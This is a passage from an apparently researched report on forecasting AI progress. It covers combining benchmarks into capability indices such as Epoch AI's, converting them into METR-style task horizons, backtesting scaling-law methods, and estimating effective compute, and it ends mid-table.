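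Giving hints also requires a verified solution to every problem. The method therefore can't be used on the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, at least until someone settles them, and it is hard to apply to judgement tasks with no agreed answer. Long software tasks are more promising, since a tester could replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this.

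When no single benchmark covers every model from the weakest to the strongest, a forecaster can put several on a common scale, using easy tests to distinguish between weak models and hard tests to distinguish between strong ones.

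## Building one capability score from many benchmarks

To build a capability score, researchers have to weigh easy benchmarks against hard ones and handle missing results. Ruan and colleagues used principal components, which require a nearly complete table of results. Epoch AI fits an S-curve to every benchmark at once, which works even when most of the table is empty.

### Principal components and model families

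Ruan and colleagues used a table of scores for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, with less than 1% of the entries missing. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. This first component was roughly a general average, and it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variation, so three numbers per model preserve almost all the information in the eight scores.

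Writing S for a model's component scores, Ruan and colleagues connect compute to a new task with two equations:

S = θ × log(compute) + ν

logit(score on the new task) = β × S + α

Each family has its own θ and ν, but β and α are the same for all families. Suppose two families both gain one unit of S from ten times the compute, but one has a ν that is lower by 0.5. That family needs 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute as the other to reach the same S. The second equation then predicts the same score for both.

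An ordinary scaling law needs several models from one family, and most families have only three to five. Because all families share the second equation, researchers can fit it to models from all of them. The equation also doesn't include training compute, so it applies to models such as GPT-4 whose compute is secret. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues closely predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks. They found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough for many such predictions.

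The method is less suited to long trends. The components are sums of raw scores, so they stop changing when new models approach the maximum on all eight benchmarks. Adding harder benchmarks leaves gaps in the table, because researchers rarely run old models on new tests.

### Epoch AI's joint fit

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from one formula for every model and benchmark:

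score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, not compute, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard. The formula resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate ability from answers to test questions, but it uses each benchmark's overall score instead of individual answers.

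Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A full table would have 6,802 entries, so about 80% were missing. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the measured ones. The fit estimates 253 numbers and takes a few seconds.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 4. On the older one, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 88%. On the newer one, Q scores 12% and model R scores 50%. The logit of 88% is 2, so Q's capability is 2/4 = 0.5 above the older benchmark's difficulty and, by the same calculation, 0.5 below the newer one's. The newer benchmark is therefore harder by 1.0, and R is more capable than P by 1.0, although nobody has run them on the same test. The formula also predicts that R would score 98% on the older benchmark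 and P would score 2% on the newer one.

Many scales fit the scores equally well, because doubling every C and D and halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does adding 1 to every C and D. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the slope of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. A model with a capability of 0 then has a predicted WinoGrande score of 50%, and a model with a capability of 1 has a predicted score of 73%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65, which give predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

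WinoGrande barely separates those two models, but harder benchmarks do, and the joint fit combines all the benchmarks into one series. Although the fit uses neither dates nor compute, the capability scores of record-setting models since 2023 have risen almost linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random selections of the benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 units a year.

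A forecaster can extend this line and convert the result back into a score on any benchmark in the fit. If the best model scores 20% on a benchmark with a slope of 4, another 0.55 units of capability raises the logit from −1.39 to 0.81 and the score to 69%. The newest benchmarks are harder to forecast this way because most of their scores are still close to zero. Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates their difficulty.

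### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of these estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier edition used 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now lists 59, with scores for 264 models. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI takes the best result from any reasoning setting, so a model tested at many settings has more chances of a lucky result.

The index uses a different scale from the paper. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These models are about 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit is roughly 24 index points. A rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore roughly 13 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Frontier models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The table gives some of the record scores.

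| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide, equivalent to over five months of progress at 14 points a year.

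The record has since risen to 173, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2*. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's score, it would not have reached 173 until about March 2027. But the best scores on some of the benchmarks behind the index are now at or near the maximum. The same page lists best scores of 100% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 and 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The estimates for the top models therefore depend on the benchmarks where their scores still differ.

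New results can also change the scores of old models, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 150 in the data behind the frontier trend but 152 on the page that lists the new record. A forecaster who mixes scores from different editions could mistake such revisions for progress.

### From capability score to task horizon

An index value has little meaning by itself, so Ho and colleagues converted capability into a task horizon. They took the models for which METR had published horizons, fitted a line to about 60% of them and kept the rest for validation. The result was

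horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median was 62%. For GPT-5, which has a capability score of 2.65, the formula gives a horizon of 181 minutes, about a third more than the 137 minutes METR measured.

A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, in a year. The doubling time is

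12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 4.1 months

The paper gives this figure as about 4 months in a footnote but about 5 months in the main text. Five months would correspond to growth of 0.45 units a year, the lower end of the interval.

The paper also forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. It must be counting all 168 hours in each week. It forecasts a capability of 4.4 in one place and 4.5 in another, and at 4.5 the formula gives 2,781 hours, which is 16.6 weeks of 168 hours. Seventeen 40-hour weeks would require a capability of only about 4.1. METR measures horizons in working time, and 2,781 hours is about 70 working weeks, four times as long as the forecast appears if readers assume 40-hour weeks. The forecast is best read as 17 working months, since a working month is about 167 hours.

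A horizon of one working month requires a capability score of 3.74, which is 1.09 units higher than GPT-5's in August 2025. When models will reach that score depends on the growth rate, and Ho and colleagues report several.

| Models used | Units a year | Horizon doubles every | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including models from before 2023 | 0.42 | 5.4 months | March 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 0.55 | 4.1 months | July 2027 |
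| Since a break in April 2024 | 0.69 | 3.3 months | March 2027 |

These dates span a year, almost as much as the dates from extending METR's own series, so using a capability score does not remove the problem of choosing a data window. Ho and colleagues prefer to start in 2023 because earlier data are sparse. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a commenter objected that leaving out older models makes it hard to tell whether the method will still work once today's benchmarks are saturated.

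The evidence for the 2024 break is mixed. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before it and twice as fast afterward. But when Ho and colleagues ran the same test on artificial data with no acceleration, the test found one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar acceleration of 90% in the index, but only 40% in METR's horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration in three measures but not in a fourth, built from a machine-learning benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. The fourth measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break. A line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

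Models with the same capability score can have very different time horizons. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's, although both score 150 in the frontier data. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. Even if the higher score of 152 is right for Opus 4.5, the two-point difference explains only a factor of 1.3.

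Epoch AI has since added METR's horizons to the benchmarks in the index. Anyone who now fits a conversion from the index to horizons is partly predicting the horizon from itself, and the fit will look better than it should. The code is public, so a forecaster can avoid this by recalculating the index without METR's data.

### Whether the units are equal

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, and compares the index to IQ.

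Algebra supports the objection. Define a new score K = e^C and convert each difficulty in the same way. The formula becomes

score = σ(α × (ln K − ln K_D))

where K_D is the converted difficulty. This fits the data exactly as well as the original. But capability that rises by 0.55 units a year on the old scale grows by 73% a year on the new one, so the same results show either linear or exponential progress. The ranking of models stays the same, but a straight line drawn through K leads to a different forecast from one drawn through C.

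The benchmark data only weakly constrain the choice of scale. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, it predicted left-out scores about equally well. Their scale has some outside support from task horizons, since the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in line with C. That is a reason to extrapolate C when forecasting horizons, but it doesn't prove that a one-point gain represents the same improvement in capability everywhere on the index.

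### Models with different strengths

If one number determines all of a model's scores, a model that leads another on one benchmark should lead it on every benchmark. Real results often don't follow this pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, GPT-6 Astra beats Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 65.5% to 61.2% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, but loses 41.4% to 53.9% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows.

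Ho and colleagues looked for such patterns in the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. This difference in focus might also explain part of the gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, because METR's tasks are mostly software work. In a separate analysis, Burnham at Epoch AI found a second component that he called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

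A single score is still useful despite these exceptions. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions explain 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can be used to forecast one kind of work. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

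A statistical model that gives each AI model several capability scores can describe different strengths, but it needs more data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each AI model separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent and older question-answering tests. This four-score version predicted left-out scores much better than a single-score version. Part of that advantage may come from the human results in the data, because people easily solve many puzzles that AI models fail, and a single score cannot represent both humans and AI models well.

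Only 6% of the table behind the four-score model was filled, and repeated runs at first gave different sets of axes. To make them agree, the researchers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. The second assumption builds some of the expected progress into the trend. Frontier models had no results on the older question-answering tests, so their position on that axis comes from the assumptions. The researchers therefore left that axis out of their forecasts.

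A capability score also assumes that each benchmark's difficulty and slope stay the same over time. If developers train on similar questions, or the answers leak, newer models score higher without becoming more capable in general, and the fit overestimates their capabilities. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing recent benchmarks that developers report in their own publications with others they don't report. Capabilities estimated from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

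### Capability or size

In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asks whether scores built from benchmarks measure capability at all. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. Kearns argues that the main factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for model size.

This can happen even if two skills are related only through model size. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores both rise with size, which accounts for 80% of the variance of each, and that the remaining variance in one is independent of that in the other. Among models of the same size, the mathematics score then doesn't help predict the coding score. Across all models, however, the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component explains 90% of the variation, which looks like a strong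 general ability.

Kearns compared three approaches on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open models, using the subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Latent factor models, which psychologists use for human abilities, explain scores by hidden capabilities but leave out model size. The principal components of Ruan and colleagues leave out measurement error, so their capability estimates can include noise from the chosen benchmarks. In Kearns's own structured capabilities model, size influences a model's capabilities, and the capabilities determine its scores apart from some measurement error.

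The structured model fitted better than the latent factor model, after allowing for the number of parameters, and no longer produced one dominant factor. More importantly for forecasting, it predicted scores on held-out subtasks more accurately than the observational scaling law did.

Ruan and colleagues might accept part of this criticism, since they proposed their components as a substitute for scale that works across families. A score that mixes size with skill can still forecast the frontier while both grow together. If they stop growing together, for instance because developers stop enlarging their models and get most of their gains from post-training on code, the past relation between the score and other benchmarks may no longer hold. Kearns's model could help detect this, but it requires the size of each model, which the developers of leading models rarely publish.

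## Testing the methods against each other on past data

Forecasters can choose between methods by backtesting them, which means fitting each method to earlier results and comparing its forecasts with later results. Two studies of models trained with a single recipe reached different conclusions about whether an intermediate step helps. In a third study, of models from many developers, combining release dates with a capability score gave the most accurate frontier forecasts, but the test covered only a few models over a few months.

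### How to run a fair backtest

The models used for testing have to lie beyond the models used for fitting, in the direction of the forecast. To test forecasts of later models, the forecaster fits on models released before some date and tests on those released after it. For forecasts of larger models, the forecaster fits on models trained with less than some amount of compute and tests on those trained with more. Holding out models at random makes the test too easy, because most held-out models then fall between models used for fitting, and even a curve that goes badly wrong further out will pass close to them.

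Pimpale and colleagues used an expanding window, which gives several tests from one set of data. They sorted their models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each method to the first group, and forecast the second. They then added the second group to the fit to forecast the third, and added the third to forecast the fourth.

Data from after the cut-off must stay out of every step, including the calculation of any capability score. When Pimpale and colleagues tested PC-1 as a predictor, they used only models released up to the cut-off and left out the benchmark they were predicting. This is harder to do with Elo. Their data table has one Elo rating per model, so the early fits probably used ratings that reflect votes cast after the cut-off. Epoch AI's index has the same problem, because new results can change the scores of old models.

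The choice of method can also leak information from the test data. If someone tries five formulas on the test models and reports the best, the reported error will usually be too low, and they can only find out by how much by testing that formula on new models.

Which models to test a method on depends on what is being forecast. Pimpale and colleagues first tested how well four quantities predict benchmark scores across all models. Release date did worst, with a typical error of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for PC-1. Dates predict poorly here because developers keep releasing small, weak models alongside their best ones, so this result is no reason to avoid dates when forecasting only the best model.

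Studies also measure errors differently. Two common measures are

root mean square error = √(average of (forecast − actual)²)

mean relative error = average of |forecast − actual| / actual

A miss of two points is a relative error of 10% if the actual score is 20%, but only 2.5% if it is 80%. Relative errors therefore look smaller on easy benchmarks.

Finally, researchers should report how far a backtest extrapolates, either in months or as a multiple of the largest compute budget used in fitting. They should also compare each method with a forecast that the current record won't change, because if a method can't beat that forecast, there is no evidence that it can predict progress.

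### The OLMo ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. The forecasts used a "ladder" of 16 smaller models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of text. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models combined. The 7-billion and 13-billion models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute, respectively, as the largest ladder run.

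The forecast had two steps. Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the 16 finished runs, predicted the bits per byte on each benchmark's correct answers. An S-curve then converted bits per byte into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the S-curve to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). They also added an artificial point with zero bits per byte and 100% accuracy, so that noisy data would not produce a meaningless curve.

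On four multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts for both models were within about 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. The forecasts were worst on ARC-Challenge, where the larger model was forecast to score 52.7% and scored 63.8%. Bhagia and colleagues had left out two more benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores on them did not rise steadily along the ladder. A developer can make that check before training the large model, but the results therefore cover only benchmarks that already looked predictable.

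They also tested the accuracy step alone by giving it the target models' actual bits per byte. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, this step's prediction was 7.6% too low. The loss forecast was also too pessimistic, so the full chain's prediction was 16.9% too low. On Social IQa, the accuracy step's prediction was 4.7% too high, but a pessimistic loss forecast more than offset this, so the full chain's prediction was only 2.0% too low, partly by luck.

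Fluctuations in a benchmark's loss might help a developer tell in advance which forecasts to trust. Bhagia and colleagues measured these fluctuations over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, the size of the fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy step. However, most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and the largest error. Without it, the correlation is about 0.33.

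The size of the ladder had a clearer effect. Using only the smallest runs, with 0.1% of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model instead of 3.2%, raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%.

Bhagia and colleagues tested whether the intermediate step helped by merging the two formulas into one that predicts accuracy directly from model size and training tokens. The two-step fit had only a small advantage. Its relative error, averaged over the eight benchmarks, was 5.9% for the smaller target and 6.1% for the larger, compared with 6.8% and 7.1% for the one-step fit. Each method did better on four benchmarks.

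Using general loss on web text as the intermediate quantity gave lower average errors than either, at 3.0% and 5.4%. Bhagia and colleagues still preferred the loss on the benchmark's answers because it worked best on MMLU, which mattered most to them. They compared these designs on the same two target models, so the chosen method's errors may be somewhat lower than they would be on other models.

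### Apple's comparison

A year later, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and, for this comparison, kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Only about ten of their listed models at this ratio were above the cut-off, and three of those had the same size and budget.

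They tested four ways to predict accuracy from compute, two with one step and two with two. The one-step fits were their power law for the logarithm of accuracy and a "broken" power law, whose slope can change once. The two-step fits predicted the loss on correct answers from compute, then converted it into accuracy with either a straight line or an S-curve. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the fitted runs that each method explains.

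| Method | Relative error on larger models | R² on fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, power law | 2.0% | 0.986 |
| One-step, broken power law | 2.7% | 0.993 |
| Two-step, straight line | 6.7% | 0.943 |
| Two-step, S-curve | 6.4% | 0.974 |

On average, both two-step methods fitted the training data worse, as the last column shows, and also extrapolated worse. Krajewski and colleagues remark that the two-step methods often fit the training data better and still extrapolate worse, which they attribute to errors that compound from one step to the next. This is true of their example, ARC-Challenge, where the two-step S-curve fitted better than the broken power law. Compounding may explain part of the difference in extrapolation, but another possible cause is that their two-step curves had the wrong shape.

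The comparison also seems to cover fewer benchmarks than the paper suggests. The paper studies twelve benchmarks and describes the averages as covering all benchmarks, but the power law's average error of 1.96% matches the average of its published errors on just five: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The broken power law's figure also matches its average over these five. All five are multiple-choice tests of science or common sense. The power law's average error was 6.7% on the other seven, which include mathematics and programming, and the paper gives no two-step errors for comparison.

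Krajewski and colleagues also varied the cut-off between fitted and forecast runs. The one-step methods stayed accurate over a wide range of cut-offs, but the two-step methods needed much larger fitted runs before their error stayed below 10%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. The table gives the relative errors for the four benchmarks that appear in both comparisons, with the OLMo results for the smaller target model first.

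| Benchmark | OLMo, two-step | OLMo, one-step | Apple, one-step power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 9.4%, 11.4% | 6.1%, 7.9% | 2.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.9%, 17.5% | 21.7%, 22.6% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4%, 2.5% | 0.5%, 0.8% | 3.7% |
| PIQA | 1.0%, 1.1% | 0.7%, 0.6% | 1.9% |

Even in the OLMo study, the one-step fit did better than the two-step fit on three of these four benchmarks, and the two fits' averages across the four are almost equal. The two-step fit did better overall because of MMLU, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, none of which seems to be in Apple's comparison.

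The one-step formulas also differ in their number of constants. Apple's power law has two, while the merged formula that Bhagia and colleagues used has seven, which they fitted to 16 finished runs. The fit failed on CommonsenseQA. Their result is therefore evidence against fitting a flexible one-step formula to very few runs, but it provides little evidence about fitting a simple formula to many.

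The two-step fit on the OLMo ladder had an advantage because its second step could use 1,400 checkpoints that the one-step fit could not. Krajewski and colleagues appear to have fitted both kinds of method only to finished runs. If so, their two-step fits had no extra data to make up for the extra step.

The choice of inputs also matters. Apple's comparison fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters, so it needed only compute as an input. The OLMo ladder used ratios from 20 to 200, but its targets had ratios of about 570 and 380, so the forecast had to extrapolate in both ratio and compute. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a one-step formula with separate terms for model size and training tokens. Its error was 6.4% on held-out models, which had either more compute than the fitted runs or a higher ratio of tokens to parameters. They did not test a two-step fit in this harder setting.

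Extrapolation distance is a less convincing explanation, because the OLMo forecasts were more accurate than Apple's on HellaSwag and PIQA despite reaching 12 to 30 times further beyond the fitted compute. The greater distance may still be why they did so much worse on ARC-Challenge.

Researchers could resolve the disagreement directly by running both pairs of methods on both sets of models. Apple has released its losses and benchmark scores, so other researchers can do half of this without training any models. Until then, a developer with its own model ladder can fit both kinds of method to the smaller runs and see which better forecasts the larger ones. Neither kind is likely to work if the ladder's scores are all near zero.

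### Six methods across many developers

Forecasts of the frontier have to work across models trained with different recipes. In an early test of this, Owen (2024) fitted results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, to training compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues adjusted compute using Owen's method. When a developer trains a small model on more text than is optimal, the training compute overstates how good the model should be. The adjustment uses Hoffmann's formula to estimate the model's loss, then finds the least compute that could reach that loss. Llama 3 8B used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but its adjusted compute is about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP with Hoffmann's published constants.

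Adjusted compute is therefore an estimate of loss expressed in FLOP. The methods that start from compute contain a formula for loss, but it assumes that all developers have equally good data and training techniques. None of the six methods used measurements of loss, so the study did not test a full compute chain.

The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-PRO (a harder version of MMLU) and GPQA. The table shows the root mean square error on frontier models, where 0.100 means ten percentage points.

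| Intermediate quantity | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting benchmark scores from dates through PC-1 was the most accurate method, followed by predicting them from dates through Elo. Without an intermediate step, dates did slightly worse than compute, so the benefit came from combining dates with a capability score, which pools several benchmarks (PC-1) or many votes (Elo). But predicting scores from compute through Elo had the largest error, even though a straight line from compute to Elo fitted the frontier models well, with an R² above 0.91.

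The comparison between the two columns is not perfectly fair. Pimpale and colleagues gave the compute methods each test model's actual compute, which someone forecasting a future frontier model would have to guess. This favours the compute methods, so the lower errors from dates are more impressive. However, the columns also score different models. A model is on the frontier in the date column if no earlier model scored higher, and in the compute column if no model with less compute scored higher.

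The bigger problem is that there were so few tests. The 38 models came out between March 2023 and September 2024, and their developers had published their size and training data. "Frontier" means the best of these models, so it excludes GPT-4 and Claude. On MMLU-PRO, only four models after the first group set a new record when they came out: Qwen1.5 32B, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and Qwen2.5 72B. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, no later model beat a score from January 2024, so the benchmark provided at most one test.

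All six benchmarks together supplied about 20 tests of the date methods, and a few models account for most of them. If n errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the root mean square error is roughly

root mean square error / √(2n)

With 20 errors and a value of 0.082, the estimated uncertainty is 0.013, the same as the gap between the two best methods. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a model that does unexpectedly well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. The data therefore can't show whether PC-1 is better than Elo when the input is the date.

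The backtest also did not include a forecast of no change. On MMLU-PRO, a forecast that the record would stay where it was at each cut-off would have missed the later records by 2 to 9 points. Over all six benchmarks, the published scores imply that such a forecast would have had an error between 0.06 and 0.12, depending on where the groups divide, how ties are counted and how the errors are averaged. The best method's error, 0.082, is inside that range. Progress within such short windows was too small to show clearly that any of the six methods could predict it.

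Faulty scores can also distort such a small test. In the data table, Qwen2 72B scores 38% on the hardest MATH problems, while its successor, Qwen2.5 72B, scores 1%. The leaderboard probably misread the newer model's answers.

### The January 2026 forecasts

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026 by predicting Elo ratings from dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They used this method, their second-best, because nearly all frontier models had Elo ratings, while many lacked the benchmark results that PC-1 requires.

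The researchers made two kinds of forecast. The low forecast was for models in a simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and it used data from running 17 models in that agent. The high forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards, where developers had often built the agent around the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best public agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
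| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | none |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches the human experts who set the baseline. The RE-Bench forecast used data from METR on eight models.

According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Verified by February 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast of 87% was about six points too high. That is less than the method's typical error in the backtest, even though this forecast looked about a year ahead and the backtest looked only a few months ahead. At the pace the forecast predicted, the real score was roughly three months behind. A forecast of no progress would have been about 19 points too low, because the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2% at the time of the forecast.

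The forecasts were too high, which is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they might be too low, having fitted them mostly to models released before reasoning models. One possible explanation is that they assumed scores could reach 100%, while the benchmark's faulty tasks may have held scores down.

They also expected a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos scored 93.9% later in 2026, within that interval. But some models had probably seen answers to the benchmark during training, so the result is better evidence that the published score can be forecast than that the ability to repair software can be.

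The forecasts for a simple agent are harder to check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. At the pace of the low forecast, that gap equals about 14 months of progress. Comparing the 54% forecast with a developer's headline score would therefore mostly measure the difference between agents. A fair check would run the models of January 2026 with the original agent and the same limits of 50 messages and two million tokens.

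The same applies to the lower Cybench forecast and to RE-Bench, where METR had made little effort to get the best performance from each model. The 66% forecast for Cybench is comparable to the best public score only if that score comes from the same tasks and number of attempts. Chance also matters because Cybench has only 40 tasks. At a true success rate of 66%, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so even a forecast that matched the true rate could easily miss the measured score by more than the SWE-bench forecast did.

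### What these tests show about forecasts several years ahead

Small errors in a trend's slope have little effect on forecasts a few months ahead, but they become the main source of error over several years. Suppose two methods both put today's best score on a benchmark at 50%, but one predicts faster growth by 0.3 logits a year. After three months, their forecasts differ by about two points, far less than the typical error in the six-method backtest. After three years, they differ by 21 points. A backtest with windows of two or three months is too short to show which of the two is right.

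The tests within one recipe cover a much wider range of compute. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, the 200-fold extrapolation on the OLMo ladder equals almost six years of growth, and Apple's 6.7-fold extrapolation about two. But frontier recipes change many times in six years, so the OLMo result does not support forecasts for whichever model is best in 2032.

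The studies that cover a long range of compute hold the recipe fixed, and the study in which recipes change covers only a short time. Forecasting the frontier several years ahead requires extrapolating over a long range of compute while recipes change, and little data exists to test such a forecast. METR's series of task horizons begins in 2019, so it has only two non-overlapping three-year windows, and the first contains very few models.

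A forecaster can still learn from running the same backtest at several distances, such as three, six and twelve months, and plotting the errors. If the errors stay about the same, they come mainly from noise in individual scores, and a longer forecast may not be much worse. If they grow in proportion to time, the slope is wrong and the forecast needs a much wider interval. In their most uncertain forecast, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a wide 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

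## Estimating effective compute when it cannot be observed

A compute-chain model of frontier AI uses effective compute, the product of training compute C and the accumulated efficiency gain A. Outsiders can't measure either factor for the best current models, and published central estimates of the yearly growth in A range from 1.6-fold to about 60-fold.

### Why neither factor is well observed

Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* matches METR's task horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates, but it has no compute figures for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Opus.

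A count of pretraining operations would also miss much of the compute developers now use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones. A commenter on the post estimated that chips generating these attempts for a large model reach about 12% of their maximum speed, compared with about 40% in pretraining. A FLOP total would therefore understate how much hardware reinforcement learning uses. Reasoning models use additional compute when they answer questions, so two models with equal training compute can score differently if one uses more per answer. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend.

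Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, also makes effective compute harder to estimate. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The usual count leaves out the teacher's compute, so the small model looks far more efficient than one trained from scratch.

Researchers can't measure efficiency directly, so they infer it from results. They estimate what a model's compute would have achieved with earlier methods and attribute the rest of its performance to algorithmic progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading term because much of "the remainder after compute" comes from better training data.

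### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose the task horizon depends only on effective compute. On a log scale,

log(horizon growth) = s × (log(compute growth) + log(algorithmic growth))

The slope s determines how much the horizon gains from effective compute. With s = 0.8, ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as long. Solving for algorithmic growth gives

algorithmic growth = (horizon growth)^(1/s) / (compute growth)

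METR's doubling time of 130.8 days for models released since 2023 is equivalent to sevenfold growth a year. Compute growth is less certain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, while Pimpale and colleagues cite a nine-month doubling time, or 2.5-fold a year. The table shows the yearly factor of algorithmic progress that each combination implies.

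| Slope s | Compute grows 2.5× a year | 4.1× a year | 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
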